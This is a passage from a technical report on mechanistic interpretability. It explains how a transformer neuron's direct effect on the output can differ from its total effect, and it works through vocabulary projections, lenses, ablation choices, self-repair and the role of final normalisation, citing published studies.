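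Few neurons write a vector half as long as the rest of their block's output, but typical cosines are also much smaller than 0.45. If a neuron's cosine with the rest is −0.04, a vector only 5% as long as the rest will still have a positive cosine with the full output. If 3,072 neurons wrote equally long vectors in random directions, their average cosine with the full sum would be about +0.02, although the leave-one-out average would be zero. GPT-2 and some other models also add a constant bias vector to the block's output. The bias does not come from any neuron, so an analyst should say whether $b_{-i}$ includes it.

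A neuron can oppose the rest of its block overall while still pushing the logit difference in the same direction. Suppose the neuron adds (0.5, −3, 0) and the rest of the block adds (2, 1, 0). Their cosine is −0.29 because their second coordinates have opposite signs, yet both raise the logit difference. Checking whether the neuron opposes the block's effect on the target therefore requires comparing the dot products $q \cdot a_i w_i$ and $q \cdot b_{-i}$ as well as computing the cosine.

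This comparison is most informative in the last layer. No later block processes a last-layer neuron's output at the position of the prediction, so the neuron's total effect is its direct effect plus any change it causes through the final normalisation. A last-layer neuron that opposes the rest of its block along the readout therefore cannot raise the target through a later feed-forward block. In earlier layers, the same cosine does not determine the total effect.

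Opposition to a prediction is common. Oskin added up the contributions for and against the predicted token in 18 models. The contributions against it were typically seven times as large as the net result, and 20 times as large in the main model, which has the architecture of GPT-2 small. Most of this opposition doesn't seem to target particular tokens. Oskin looked for components whose removal would make a losing candidate the predicted token, and found that the push against such candidates was no different from the push against any other token. A negative dot product is therefore weak evidence that the neuron's function is to suppress the target.

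### What a list of tokens reveals

Many analyses stop at the list of highest-scoring tokens. Oskin found that a write vector alone narrows down what a component helps the model predict to about a seventh of the vocabulary, or around 7,000 tokens for a vocabulary like GPT-2's, which has about 50,000. The tokens that a component helps to produce depended about equally on its weights and on when it was active. Oskin therefore names components by the predictions they drive, and could name close to half of the components in every model this way.

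The lists are often hard to interpret. Oh and colleagues used language models to classify the 16 most promoted tokens of each of 1,152 randomly chosen neurons from their 405-million-parameter models. The classifiers found a shared subject in 5% of the lists, mostly word fragments in 43%, and no dominant pattern in 49%. A list also describes only one stage of training. Among the neurons with the strongest link between their read and write vectors, the tokens promoted early in training had nothing in common with those promoted at the end.

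Avrahamy and colleagues make the best case for reading weights through the vocabulary. They argue that a neuron's vector often mixes several concepts, so its raw projection looks jumbled even when each concept would make sense alone. Their method, ROTATE, searches for nearby vectors whose token scores have high kurtosis, meaning that a few tokens have extreme scores and most have scores near the average. It starts from the neuron's weight vector and learns a reflection that raises the kurtosis, with a penalty for moving too far from the original direction. It then masks the tokens responsible for the high kurtosis and repeats the search, up to 50 times. This produces vectors called vocabulary channels without using any text or running the model.

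Kurtosis is a reasonable guide to whether a vector represents one concept. Earlier work had identified write vectors in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B that each promoted a single concept. The median vector among these had a higher kurtosis than 90% of randomly chosen neurons in Llama and 95% in OLMo.

The channels contain many words that the raw projection misses. For 20 neurons in Gemma-2-2B, 97% of the channels' top tokens were outside the raw projection's top 200. Their median rank in the raw projection was 122,302 out of 256,000, close to the 128,000 expected for tokens chosen at random. This could mean that the raw list omits much of what a vector encodes, or that the search partly creates the concepts it finds. Two results count against the second explanation. Searches from different starting points found similar channels, with an average cosine of 0.9, and removing a channel from a gate read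 vector mostly silenced the neuron on the inputs matched to that channel. The ranks also come from gate read vectors, so they may differ for write vectors.

The researchers inserted write vectors into a prompt that leads the model to repeat words, and recorded what it generated. Removing one channel from a vector reduced that channel's tokens by 87–90%, while removing a different channel raised them by 14–24%. The model can evidently decode separate concepts from the vector. But the experiment does not measure the neuron's direct effect, which is what happens to the next token when the neuron becomes active in ordinary text.

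The method's other successes are on the input side. Descriptions built from the read vectors won comparisons two to three times as often as descriptions based on the text that most activated the neuron. A simpler method that worked down the raw list of top tokens did no better than chance. Avrahamy and colleagues acknowledge that ROTATE cannot describe neurons that work in directions unrelated to the vocabulary, such as those that regulate confidence or track position. An opposed neuron that acts mainly through later layers could easily be one of these.

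### Testing the signs by patching

Some direct readings use a direction other than a difference between two tokens. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) trained a linear classifier, or probe, to tell toxic comments from harmless ones using the final layer's residual stream. The probe's weights give a "toxic" direction, which plays the same role as the readout direction $q$. They then studied how direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fine-tunes a model on pairs of preferred and rejected texts, makes a model less toxic.

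They took the neurons whose contribution along the toxic direction fell during fine-tuning and grouped them by two signs: that of the write vector's alignment with the toxic direction and that of the original activation. The product of the two signs shows whether a neuron directly pushed toward the toxic direction or away from it before fine-tuning.

| Write vector's alignment with toxicity | Activation | Direct push before fine-tuning | Share in GPT-2 Medium | Share in Llama-3.1-8B |
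|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Toward toxicity | 6.9% | 25.4% |
| Positive | Negative | Away from it | 39.1% | 24.4% |
| Negative | Positive | Away from it | 3.2% | 24.6% |
| Negative | Negative | Toward toxicity | 50.9% | 25.5% |

Half of these neurons in GPT-2 Medium pushed toward toxicity because their write vectors pointed away from it and their activations were negative. An analyst who ignored the activations would have concluded that these neurons reduced toxicity. GPT-2 has no gated neurons, so its negative activations come from GELU, which outputs small negative values for negative inputs. Each of these activations is weak, but there are very many of them.

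To test the groups, Yang and colleagues used activation patching. They set the chosen neurons in the original model to their average activations after DPO fine-tuning, then measured the toxicity of the text the model generated. Patching just the neurons whose top tokens included toxic words, which were the most readable, reproduced only 0.4% to 20% of DPO's reduction in toxicity, depending on the model. Patching the 256 neurons most closely aligned with the probe reproduced 2.5% to 24%.

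Patching all four groups worked much better.

| Model | Original toxicity | After DPO | After patching all four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.138 |

As a check, the researchers patched the neurons whose contribution along the toxic direction had risen, and toxicity went up. The signs of direct contributions therefore predicted behaviour well in aggregate, with the rest of the network not held fixed.

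However, the four groups together contain between 57,501 and 239,460 neurons, and a set that large can behave as predicted even if many of its members do the opposite. The result also depends on treating toxicity as one direction. When the researchers used three toxic directions in GPT-2 Medium, most write vectors aligned positively with some and negatively with others. The sign therefore depends on the direction chosen as well as the neuron, just as it depends on the choice of a rival token.

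### When projection and removal disagree

A stricter test of a direct reading is to remove the components and check whether the output changes as expected. Oskin ranked components by their signed contribution to the predicted token and removed them from the top. In the main model, removing 13 was typically enough to change the prediction, and removing 128 changed nearly every prediction. Removing the same number of random components changed at most 5% of predictions. Direct contributions are therefore a good guide to which components matter most for a prediction.

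They were a poorer guide to how much the components matter. When Oskin removed the top 4, 16 or 64 components, the target's logit fell by only 42%, 50% and 47% of what their contributions predicted. Oskin attributes the shortfall to the remaining components, which compute something different once the others are gone. In the terms of this report, the indirect effect had the opposite sign and cancelled about half of the direct effect. (The figures are for the target's own logit. A change in the final scale can affect that measurement, so some of the shortfall may have a different cause.)

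Oh and colleagues compared direct and total effects for single neurons, but focused mainly on how a neuron's write vector relates to its read vector. They averaged the read vector over many inputs, accounting for the slope of the activation function and the normalisation before the block, and took its dot product with the write vector. In their 405-million-parameter models, the result was negative for 83% of neurons, so most neurons write against the direction that activates them. They call the 16 neurons in each block whose dot products are largest in magnitude the block's core, and nearly all of these dot products were negative.

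A neuron can write against its own read vector without opposing the block or the target. In one 405-million-parameter model, 167 of the 381 core neurons that do this raised the correct token's logit on average, with later layers free to respond. In OLMo-1B, 177 of 243 did. A negative cosine between a neuron's read and write vectors therefore doesn't show which way the neuron moves the output.

For core neurons, the median ratio of total to direct effect on the target's logit was below 0.1, so later blocks cancelled more than 90% of the direct effect. The median ratio was about 0.75 for the neurons with the strongest direct effect. Because these are medians, some individual neurons may have had effects that changed sign.

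A further experiment did find sign changes, though for groups of neurons. In eight-block models trained from three random starting points, Oh and colleagues compared each core's direct contribution to the correct token with the effect of removing the whole core. The two estimates had opposite signs in 8 of the 24 blocks. The sign of the direct contribution was uncertain in 6 of the 24, so some of the disagreements may be noise. The experiment also does not show whether any single neuron's effect changed sign.

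Reversing write vectors also moved the output in the opposite direction from the one a reader would predict from the token lists. In the projection, the core neurons in the 405-million-parameter models promoted more common tokens than randomly chosen neurons did, so flipping their write vectors should have moved the output toward rarer tokens. When the researchers flipped the 16 most strongly opposed write vectors in every block, the output moved toward common tokens instead, and it moved further than when they flipped other neurons of similar size and activity. Negative activations could explain part of this, and flipping neurons in every block at once is a severe change.

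Oskin picked the components with the largest direct contributions, which favours cases where the direct effect exceeds the total, so these results do not show that later layers weaken most neurons' effects. Kramár and colleagues considered every neuron with a direct effect and found that the total effect was usually larger. A projection can therefore overstate or understate the effect measured by an intervention, and the typical size of the gap depends on how the researcher chose the neurons.

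### How depth changes the reading

Direct readings are more complete for late neurons, which have fewer layers after them. According to Oskin, a write made before the second layer keeps about a tenth of its direction at the readout, while a write in the last third of the model keeps up to eight tenths. The top layer is an exception, and writes there keep less of their direction.

The residual stream carries the original write forward unchanged, so the shift in direction must come from what later layers add in response. If the final change has a cosine of 0.1 with the original write, the part perpendicular to the write is about ten times as large as the part along it, compared with only three quarters as large at a cosine of 0.8. For an early neuron, the formula for $d_i$ still gives the correct direct effect, but most of the neuron's effect on the final state is in other directions.

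Oh and colleagues surveyed every neuron in three 405-million-parameter models and found a similar pattern. They measured each neuron's direct effect on the next-token logits at its strongest activations, and counted the effect as substantial if it was more than a quarter of the gap between the top two tokens. About one neuron in twelve had a substantial direct effect and acted mainly on the output, and five in six of those were in the last quarter of the layers. About seven in ten had little direct effect and acted mainly on the inputs of later neurons.

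Lowering the cutoff from 0.25 to 0.20 raises the share of all neurons above it from 10.6% to 16.8%, and raising it to 0.30 lowers the share to 7.0%. The strength of the activation matters even more. Of the neurons with a substantial push at their strongest activations, only 31% still had one at the 99th percentile of their activations, and 1% at the median. A token list from the write vector doesn't show this, because it leaves out the activation. Explaining a particular prediction therefore requires the activation on that prompt, since a neuron with a striking list may have little effect there.

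### The tuned lens

A raw projection of an early neuron's output vector ignores the layers between that neuron and the model's output. The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens try to correct for those layers by multiplying the vector by a matrix before projecting it.

To build the tuned lens, researchers train a matrix $A_\ell$ and a bias vector $b_\ell$ for each layer while keeping the model fixed. The lens computes $A_\ell x_\ell + b_\ell$ from the residual stream $x_\ell$ and passes the result through the model's final normalisation and token matrix. Training brings the resulting token probabilities as close as possible, on average, to the full model's final probabilities.

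To read a neuron, an analyst applies the matrix for the point just after the neuron's block. The bias is the same with and without the neuron, so it drops out of the difference. With the scale fixed, the reading is

$$\frac{a_i}{\sigma}\; q \cdot A_\ell\, w_i.$$

If $A_\ell$ were the identity matrix, this would be the ordinary direct effect.

The lens is trained to predict the model's output from a whole state, not to predict how the output responds when one neuron changes. Suppose coordinates 2 and 3 always rise together in the training text, but later layers read only coordinate 3 and use it to raise the target. The lens can predict equally well from either coordinate, so training may put some of the weight on coordinate 2. A neuron that writes only to coordinate 2 would then appear to raise the target, although no later layer responds to it.

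The matrix is also the same for every input, but in a real model the response to a neuron depends on which later neurons are active, so a single matrix can only represent a compromise between those cases. Oskin reports that a fixed linear map of the incoming state accounts for three quarters of what a layer adds to the residual stream, which suggests that a linear correction can capture much of how whole states change across layers. The correction may still be inaccurate for a single neuron, because the map's fit may depend on coordinates that usually vary together.

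Oskin's further objection to the tuned lens is that it is trained, so anyone who uses it to explain a model also has to understand the lens. Oskin's alternative needs no training. It represents each token by the average state that token produces at a given layer, and uses these averages as a basis for reading vectors at that layer.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens uses the model's own derivatives instead of a trained matrix. Oh and colleagues describe it as an average over a corpus that shows which tokens an activation promotes. In the notation used here, it can be written as

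$$\bar J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial x_{\text{final}}}{\partial x_\ell}\right], \qquad \text{reading} = \frac{a_i}{\sigma}\; q^\top \bar J_\ell\, w_i.$$

Each derivative is the identity matrix plus the response of the later layers, so the reading is the direct effect plus an average of the first-order indirect effects. Unlike a raw projection, it can show that a neuron with a negative direct effect tends to raise the target.

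The average can still be wrong for any particular prompt. Take the later unit with a threshold of 1 from the three-coordinate model. A small increase in the neuron's activation changes the logit difference at a rate of −0.5 when the later unit is inactive and +1.0 when it is active. If the unit is active in a fraction $p$ of the corpus, the averaged rate is

$$-0.5 + 1.5\,p.$$

With $p = 0.5$ the lens gives +0.25, which is too small for half of the prompts and has the wrong sign for the other half. The reading is positive only if the unit is active in more than a third of the corpus, so a different choice of text can reverse its sign. Averaging only over positions where the neuron is active, separately for positive and negative activations, would make the result more relevant to the neuron but would not remove the variation among those positions.

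A linear approximation causes errors even without averaging. As in the earlier threshold example, a derivative taken where a later unit is inactive misses the effect of activating that unit.

The accuracy of a linear estimate depends on the size of the change in activation. Oh and colleagues scaled single neurons' activations up and down by half and measured the inputs of neurons in all later blocks. Curvature amounted to less than 2% of the response, so a linear estimate worked well over that range. They did not measure the effect after the later neurons' activation functions or at the readout, and halving a neuron's activation is a smaller change than removing it. For a single prompt, an analyst can avoid the averaging by taking the gradient of the logit difference on that prompt. To avoid the linear approximation as well, the analyst has to change the neuron's activation and rerun the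 later layers.

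## Measuring the total effect and separating its direct part

Changing a neuron's activation and rerunning the later layers gives its total effect on the model's output for a prompt. Separating the direct part takes one more calculation with the same change.

### The runs

1. Run the model on the prompt. Save the neuron's activation $a_i$, the output of every attention and feed-forward block at the position of the prediction, the final scale $\sigma$ and the logit difference $D$.
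2. Run it again with the neuron's activation replaced by $a_i'$, and let everything after the neuron recompute. Save the same quantities. The change in $D$ is the total effect.
3. Calculate the direct effect, $(a_i' - a_i)(q \cdot w_i)/\sigma$, from the saved values. This needs no new pass through the model, because the later outputs and the scale stay frozen at their values from the first run.

Isolating the direct effect requires freezing the whole output of each later block. Some analyses freeze only the attention pattern, the weights that attention places on earlier positions. The vectors that attention copies and the feed-forward outputs can then still change, so the result mixes direct and indirect effects.

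How to treat the final scale $\sigma$ is a separate decision because the scale isn't the output of any block. Suppose $q \cdot x$ is 20 in the first run and $\sigma$ is 4, so $D$ is 5. Ablating a neuron directly lowers $q \cdot x$ by 0.4, and the later blocks respond by raising it by 0.2. The ablation also shrinks the final state, so $\sigma$ falls to 3.92 whether or not the later blocks respond.

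| Later outputs | Final scale | Logit difference | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Frozen | 19.6 / 4.00 = 4.90 | −0.10 |
| Frozen | Recomputed | 19.6 / 3.92 = 5.00 | 0.00 |
| Recomputed | Frozen | 19.8 / 4.00 = 4.95 | −0.05 |
| Recomputed | Recomputed | 19.8 / 3.92 = 5.05 | +0.05 |

The direct effect is −0.10 and the total effect is +0.05. Recomputing the later blocks' outputs with the scale frozen only halves the direct effect, to −0.05. Recomputing the scale as well reverses the sign. An analyst who skipped the frozen-scale run could wrongly attribute the reversal to a later feed-forward block.

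Papers differ on which of these results to call the direct effect. McGrath and colleagues freeze the scale, as in the definition used here. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) subtract a component from the final state and then normalise again, so their "direct effect" includes the change in scale.

Each later block also normalises its own input. The run that measures the total effect should recompute these normalisation scales, and any change they cause counts as part of that block's response.

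### Choosing the replacement value

Zero ablation treats zero as the neuron's resting value. This is reasonable for a ReLU neuron that is inactive on most text, but less so for a neuron whose activation averages 0.8, because the later layers rarely receive a state without its contribution. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, considers zero ablation generally unprincipled except for units whose default value is zero. His example is the features of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a model's activations as a large set of mostly inactive features.

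Mean ablation treats the neuron's average contribution as a constant background and measures only how its contribution on this prompt differs from that average. The average depends on the text and positions used to compute it, and it may be a value that the neuron hardly ever takes. For example, a gated neuron that is at +3 on half of its inputs and −3 on the other half averages zero, a value it never takes.

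Resampled ablation replaces the neuron's activation with one from a run on another input, so the value is one that the neuron really produces. Its assumption lies in the choice of input. Mueller gives the pair "The manager" and "The managers", which differ in number and so in whether "is" or "are" should follow. Swapping an activation between them tests what the neuron contributes to that choice, whereas using one from a random passage also removes everything else the activation carries about the prompt. Single swaps are noisy. McGrath and colleagues drew replacements from 15 other prompts for each ablation and found large differences between them. Even a realistic value can be unnatural in combination with the rest of the state, which still comes from the original prompt.

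The value that replaces a neuron's activation can change the sign of the measured effect. Suppose the activation is 0.5 on the prompt, 0.8 on average and −1.0 on another prompt, and each unit of activation directly lowers the logit difference by 1. Replacing the activation with the average directly lowers the logit difference by 0.3, while replacing it with the value from the other prompt directly raises it by 1.5.

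| Ablation | Change in activation | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Mean | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Resampled | −1.5 | +1.5 |

The direct and total effects therefore have to be measured with the same replacement. If their ratio varies a lot between ablations, some later unit has probably crossed a threshold or the response is curved.

Types of ablation also differ in how they affect the final scale. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) ablated an attention head in the last layer of Pythia-160M. On the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest, the final scale fell in 91% of cases with resampled ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another head in that layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head's direct effect on it was positive. Only the final normalisation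 could have caused this, because the attention and feed-forward blocks in a Pythia layer read the same input, so no block comes after a head in the last layer. Rushing and Nanda chose both heads because they showed the effect clearly, and a single neuron usually changes the scale less than a whole head does.

### Which blocks wrote the change

The saved outputs from the first two runs show exactly where the change in the final state came from. At the position of the prediction, write the final state in each run as the embedding plus every block's output, and subtract the first run from the second. The embedding cancels because the prompt is the same. Every block that ran before the neuron cancels too, since nothing in it depends on the neuron. The neuron's own block, in layer $k$, changes by $\Delta a_i\, w_i$, where $\Delta a_i = a_i' - a_i$. That leaves

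$$\Delta x_{\text{final}} = \Delta a_i\, w_i + \sum_{\ell>k}\Delta\mathrm{Attn}_\ell + \sum_{\ell>k}\Delta\mathrm{FFN}_\ell.$$

This holds for a change of any size. Taking the dot product with $q$ and dividing by the original $\sigma$ gives every term of the earlier sum over routes except the one for the change in scale.

The two sides of the equation should agree up to rounding error, so comparing them is a good check on the code. One neuron's effect can be small compared with the final state, so it's safer to run the test at full numerical precision. In models that normalise a block's output before adding it to the stream, the analyst has to save the normalised output, and the first term becomes the change in that output.

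McGrath and colleagues used the same kind of sum for whole layers. They ablated each layer in turn on 1,209 factual prompts and added up the changes in every later layer's contribution to the top token's logit. When they ablated early attention layers, later attention layers accounted for much of the change. The feed-forward blocks' share grew with depth, reaching nearly all of the change by layer 23 of 32.

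The accounting identifies which block wrote each change, but not how the neuron's effect reached that block. Suppose the readout direction is (1, 0, 0) and a neuron adds (0, 1, 0). Block B reads the second coordinate and adds (0, 0, 1). A later block, C, reads the third coordinate and adds (1.5, 0, 0). The accounting attributes +1.5 of the logit difference to block C and none to the neuron or block B. Yet block C doesn't read the coordinate the neuron writes to, so freezing block B would eliminate block C's change. Finding the route therefore takes further runs that disable one path at a time.

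Testing each link separately isn't enough either, because a neuron can change a later block that matters to the output without changing the output. Mueller borrows an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Mueller expects such cases to be common in neural networks unless all of the influence passes through one intermediate point, such as the whole residual stream after a layer. A single neuron or attention head usually isn't such a point.

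### Direct and total effects in published models

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave GPT-2 small the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and others like it. They scored the model by the probability it gave to end years after 32 minus the probability it gave to the rest. To get replacement activations, they ran the same sentence with a start year ending in 01. They then separated direct from indirect effects with path patching, which sends the replacement activations along chosen paths and leaves the other paths unchanged.

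| Feed-forward block | Drop from replacing the direct path | Drop from replacing paths through later feed-forward blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14% | 39% |
| 9 | 28% | 32% |
| 10 | 56% | 16% |

Block 8 therefore worked mainly through later blocks, while block 10 worked mainly through the direct path. The two drops don't have to add up to the total effect, because a difference of probabilities isn't linear in the final state.

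Hanna and colleagues then replaced the direct path of each of block 10's 3,072 neurons, and most replacements made almost no difference. None of the important neurons computed "greater than" alone, since a neuron's activation only scales a fixed pattern of effects on the years, but the ten most important together produced a rough version of it. The test couldn't detect a neuron that worked through block 11, though the 16% drop for block 10 shows that the block had some influence through this route. A neuron that directly favoured wrong years but helped the right ones through block 11 would have looked harmful. They didn't measure total effects for single neurons, so they couldn't have found such a case.

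Later in 2023, Lieberum and colleagues compared direct and total effects in Chinchilla. They chose 45 components, 32 attention heads and 13 feed-forward blocks, which together made up 80% of the summed positive direct effect on the correct letter. Because they selected for positive direct effects, they would have missed a component that directly opposed the correct letter.

Some of the mismatch they found may come from the method. They measured the direct effect as a component's contribution on a prompt, which amounts to comparing it with zero, but they measured the total effect by copying the component's activation from one prompt into a run on another. Because these are different alterations, the two numbers could differ even if no later layer responded. The researchers suggest that mixing two prompts or holding the final scale fixed may have played a part.

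The clearest mismatch was in head 18 of layer 24, which gathers information about the correct answer. The researchers replaced this head's output only in what it passed to the later heads that pick out the correct letter, and recorded where those later heads attended. No other component changed their attention to the correct letter as strongly and consistently. Most of head 18's total effect was therefore indirect, through those later heads.

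The total effects also varied widely between prompts. Over 1,024 prompts, some components had a median total effect of zero but a sizeable effect on particular prompts. When B was the correct answer, almost all 45 components had negative total effects, although the researchers had chosen them for their positive average direct effects. Many components may therefore have had total and direct effects of opposite sign, but the direct effects also varied with the correct letter. The researchers could not explain the pattern, though they suspected that backup components distorted it. They had considered using total effects to remove components from their list but decided against it.

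In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, Poonia and Jain (2025) made the same split for whole feed-forward blocks in Llama 3.2 1B. They told the model to answer multiple-choice questions as a persona, such as a "good student" or a "bad student", so that two prompts differed by one token. They kept the questions that the model answered correctly with one persona and wrongly with the other, and copied block outputs from the correct run into the wrong one. The feed-forward blocks in layers 1 to 3 had large total effects on the correct answer's logit relative to the other options, but only blocks near the end of the model had a direct effect.

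Part of this result follows from the architecture. Replacing the first feed-forward block's output at the persona token alone had almost the same effect as replacing it at every position, and that effect had to be indirect because the persona token comes before the answer. The architecture does allow a direct effect at the answer's own position, so the absence of one there is more informative. However, a block's effect is a sum over thousands of neurons, so strong direct effects from individual neurons could cancel each other out.

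### When later layers compensate for the ablation

Direct and total effects can differ because later layers make up for what an ablation removes, which researchers call self-repair. *Interpretability in the Wild* reported it in 2022 as backup behaviour, and McGrath and colleagues named it the Hydra effect in 2023. When they ablated attention layer 18 of their model, for example, attention layer 20 promoted the token more strongly. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) also counts the finding that models tolerate having their layers swapped as evidence of self-repair.

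Rushing and Nanda measure self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the ablated component's direct effect. This difference is the ablation's indirect effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

For an opposed neuron, the signs are reversed. If ablating it directly raises the logit difference by 0.5 and the later layers then lower it by 0.3, the total effect of the ablation is +0.2, so the neuron's presence still lowers the logit difference. Partial repair can make an opposed neuron's effect too small to notice, but it can't change the effect's sign.

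On average, repair is usually partial. In the middle layers of the model that McGrath and colleagues studied, later layers restored about 70% of what the ablation removed from the top token's logit. For ablations at every layer after the thirteenth, the fitted response was smaller than the direct effect. They had trained this model without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so dropout can't explain its self-repair.

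Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads in several model families, using a million tokens of ordinary text for the smaller models. The repair of a given head varied enormously from token to token, which an average hides. On some tokens the repair was larger than the head's direct effect, so the direct and total effects had opposite signs, and removing a head that directly promoted the correct token raised that token's logit. Some of these reversals may reflect an odd replacement activation, because each ablation used a value from unrelated text. An experimenter who finds a reversal on one prompt should therefore repeat the ablation with many replacements.

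Even a reversal that survives can have two explanations. The later layers may respond to the neuron all the time, in which case it does help the target in normal use. Or they may contain a backup that stays idle until the neuron's signal is missing. The reversal would then be evidence of how the ablated model works, but would reveal little about the intact one.

One can tell these cases apart by changing the activation in small steps on either side of its original value and recording the later blocks' outputs. If the outputs change at the same rate near the original value as near the ablated one, the later blocks were already responding to the neuron before the ablation. If the outputs change only near the ablated value, a backup is more likely.

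Ahmad and colleagues argue that apparent self-repair is mostly a response that was there all along. They treat every intervention as a dose $\lambda$, the signed strength of the signal that the altered neuron carries, and write a later component's contribution as

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda.$$

The slope $\gamma_r$ is the same at every dose, so an ablation only moves the component to another point on a line that it already follows. This description fitted 68 of the 81 later directions that Ahmad and colleagues tested. Rushing and Nanda had concluded that self-repair was too noisy to have a single explanation. The two findings are compatible because Ahmad and colleagues fitted their lines to averages, and a response can be regular on average but still vary from token to token.

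For the remaining cases, the experimenter can look for the backup directly. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removes the main components first and then checks which others have become important. The experimenter can similarly ablate an opposed neuron together with a suspected backup. If the backup was responsible, the total effect should then move toward the direct effect. Single ablations can miss such pairs because, as Mueller points out, removing one of two components changes nothing when either is enough to produce the output.

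### When the final normalisation causes the mismatch

Some neurons affect the output almost entirely by changing the scale of the final state. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* calls them entropy neurons, after the measure of how spread out the model's predictions are. They are in the last layer and have unusually long write vectors, but their vocabulary projections push every token by nearly the same amount.

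In GPT-2 small, the unembedding matrix maps about a dozen of the 768 directions in the residual stream to nearly zero, and the entropy neurons write almost exclusively to these directions. A more active entropy neuron makes the final residual vector longer without adding much to any logit. The normalisation then divides by a larger number, which shrinks all the logit differences in proportion. The model becomes less confident, but its top token usually stays the same.

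To test this, the researchers set neurons to their average activation on 25,600 tokens of web text, once with the final scale free to change and once with it frozen. For 100 randomly chosen last-layer neurons, the effect on the model's loss did not differ significantly between the two conditions. For six entropy neurons, freezing the scale removed much of the effect, and sometimes nearly all of it. The researchers found similar neurons in several other models, including Llama 2 7B. But they recorded only the absolute change in loss, so the results don't show how often the scale reverses the sign of a neuron's effect.

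Freezing the scale is also the right test for an opposed neuron. If the reversal disappears when the scale is frozen but the later blocks can still respond, the final normalisation was needed to produce it.

Comparing several pairs of tokens gives a second check. A change in scale moves a logit difference of 4 twice as much as a difference of 2. Removing an entropy neuron widens the existing gap, so the logit difference rises when the target leads and falls when the rival leads. A response from a later feed-forward block need not follow this pattern.

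Baroni and colleagues tested the role of normalisation by removing it from GPT-2 models. They replaced division by the scale with division by a fixed average, one normalisation step at a time, and fine-tuned the models as they went. Prediction became only slightly worse, and loss rose by 0.03 to 0.10 on a filtered set of text.

They then ablated three entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium, which changed the loss in the original model but not in the version without normalisation. The effect also shrank in a control model that they fine-tuned with normalisation intact, so fine-tuning alone weakened these neurons. But a last-layer neuron that barely changes the logits directly can affect the output only through normalisation, so normalisation is still the best explanation for the original effect. The model without normalisation was also more confident than the original, as expected if its entropy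 neurons no longer worked, although the researchers suspect other causes too.

Normalisation can also matter for ordinary components. Baroni and colleagues measured how much attention heads in GPT-2 small contribute to the correct token's logit, with the normalisation scale either frozen or recomputed. The two values differed on average by 49% of the effect's size. In the version of the model without normalisation, they were necessarily identical. The 49% figure may be different for a logit difference, which is unaffected by shifts common to all tokens. Lieberum and colleagues found that patching a single component of Chinchilla hardly changed the final scale, but they warn that zero ablation in the last few layers might change it more.

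Attribution patching, which estimates effects from gradients, was about as inaccurate without normalisation as with it on prompts where GPT-2 small had to choose between two names. Baroni and colleagues conclude that the errors probably come from the model's other nonlinear parts, the attention and feed-forward blocks.

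## Measuring alignment at later layers

A neuron shows the whole reversal if its direct output opposes the rest of its feed-forward block, its total effect has the same direction as the block's, and the change it causes aligns with the block's change at some later layer. None of the studies described so far reports all three for a single neuron. The closest result comes from Oh and colleagues, who tested groups of 16 neurons and found that the direct contribution and the effect of removal had opposite signs in 8 of 24 blocks.

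Even for groups, those counts don't establish a reversal from harmful to helpful. The direct contribution was clearly negative in 15 blocks, clearly positive in 3 and uncertain in 6, so all 8 disagreements could be in the 9 blocks where it wasn't clearly negative. The comparison also covers only the start and end of the process, so finding the layer where a sign changes requires following the neuron's effect from layer to layer.

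### Three measurements

At any later layer, an analyst can compare the change that the neuron causes in the residual stream with the change that the rest of its block causes. This takes three runs on the same prompt: the original, one without the neuron, and one without the rest of the block. Subtracting each altered state from the original gives two induced changes after layer $\ell$,

$$\Delta_i x_\ell = x_\ell - x_\ell^{\text{without } i}, \qquad \Delta_{-i}\, x_\ell = x_\ell - x_\ell^{\text{without the rest}},$$

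and the first measurement is the cosine between them. With the subtraction this way round, the signs describe the effect of the neuron's presence. Right after the neuron's own block, the cosine equals the leave-one-out comparison between $a_i w_i$ and $b_{-i}$. A rise at later layers means that the model's responses have brought the two changes closer together.

The second measurement compares the change in each later feed-forward block's output, $\Delta_i \mathrm{FFN}_\ell$, with the readout direction $q$. It identifies the blocks whose outputs shift toward the target in response to the neuron. The third compares the neuron's write vector $w_i$ with the read vectors $r_j$ of later neurons to test whether those neurons can respond to it at all. In its simplest form, this measurement uses only the weights.

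In the three-coordinate example, the neuron adds (−0.5, 1, 0) and the rest of its block adds (2, 0, 0). A later unit reads the second coordinate and raises the first.

| Point in the model | Change from the neuron | Change from the rest of the block | Cosine between them | Neuron's change along the readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the neuron's block | (−0.5, 1, 0) | (2, 0, 0) | −0.45 | −0.5 |
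| After the later unit | (1, 1, 0) | (2, 0, 0) | +0.71 | +1.0 |

The later unit's induced output is (1.5, 0, 0), which has a cosine of +1 and a dot product of +1.5 with the readout direction. Its read vector is (0, 1, 0), which has a cosine of +0.89 with the neuron's write vector. So the neuron writes mostly along the direction the unit reads, the unit's response pushes toward the target, and the neuron's change ends up roughly aligned with the block's.

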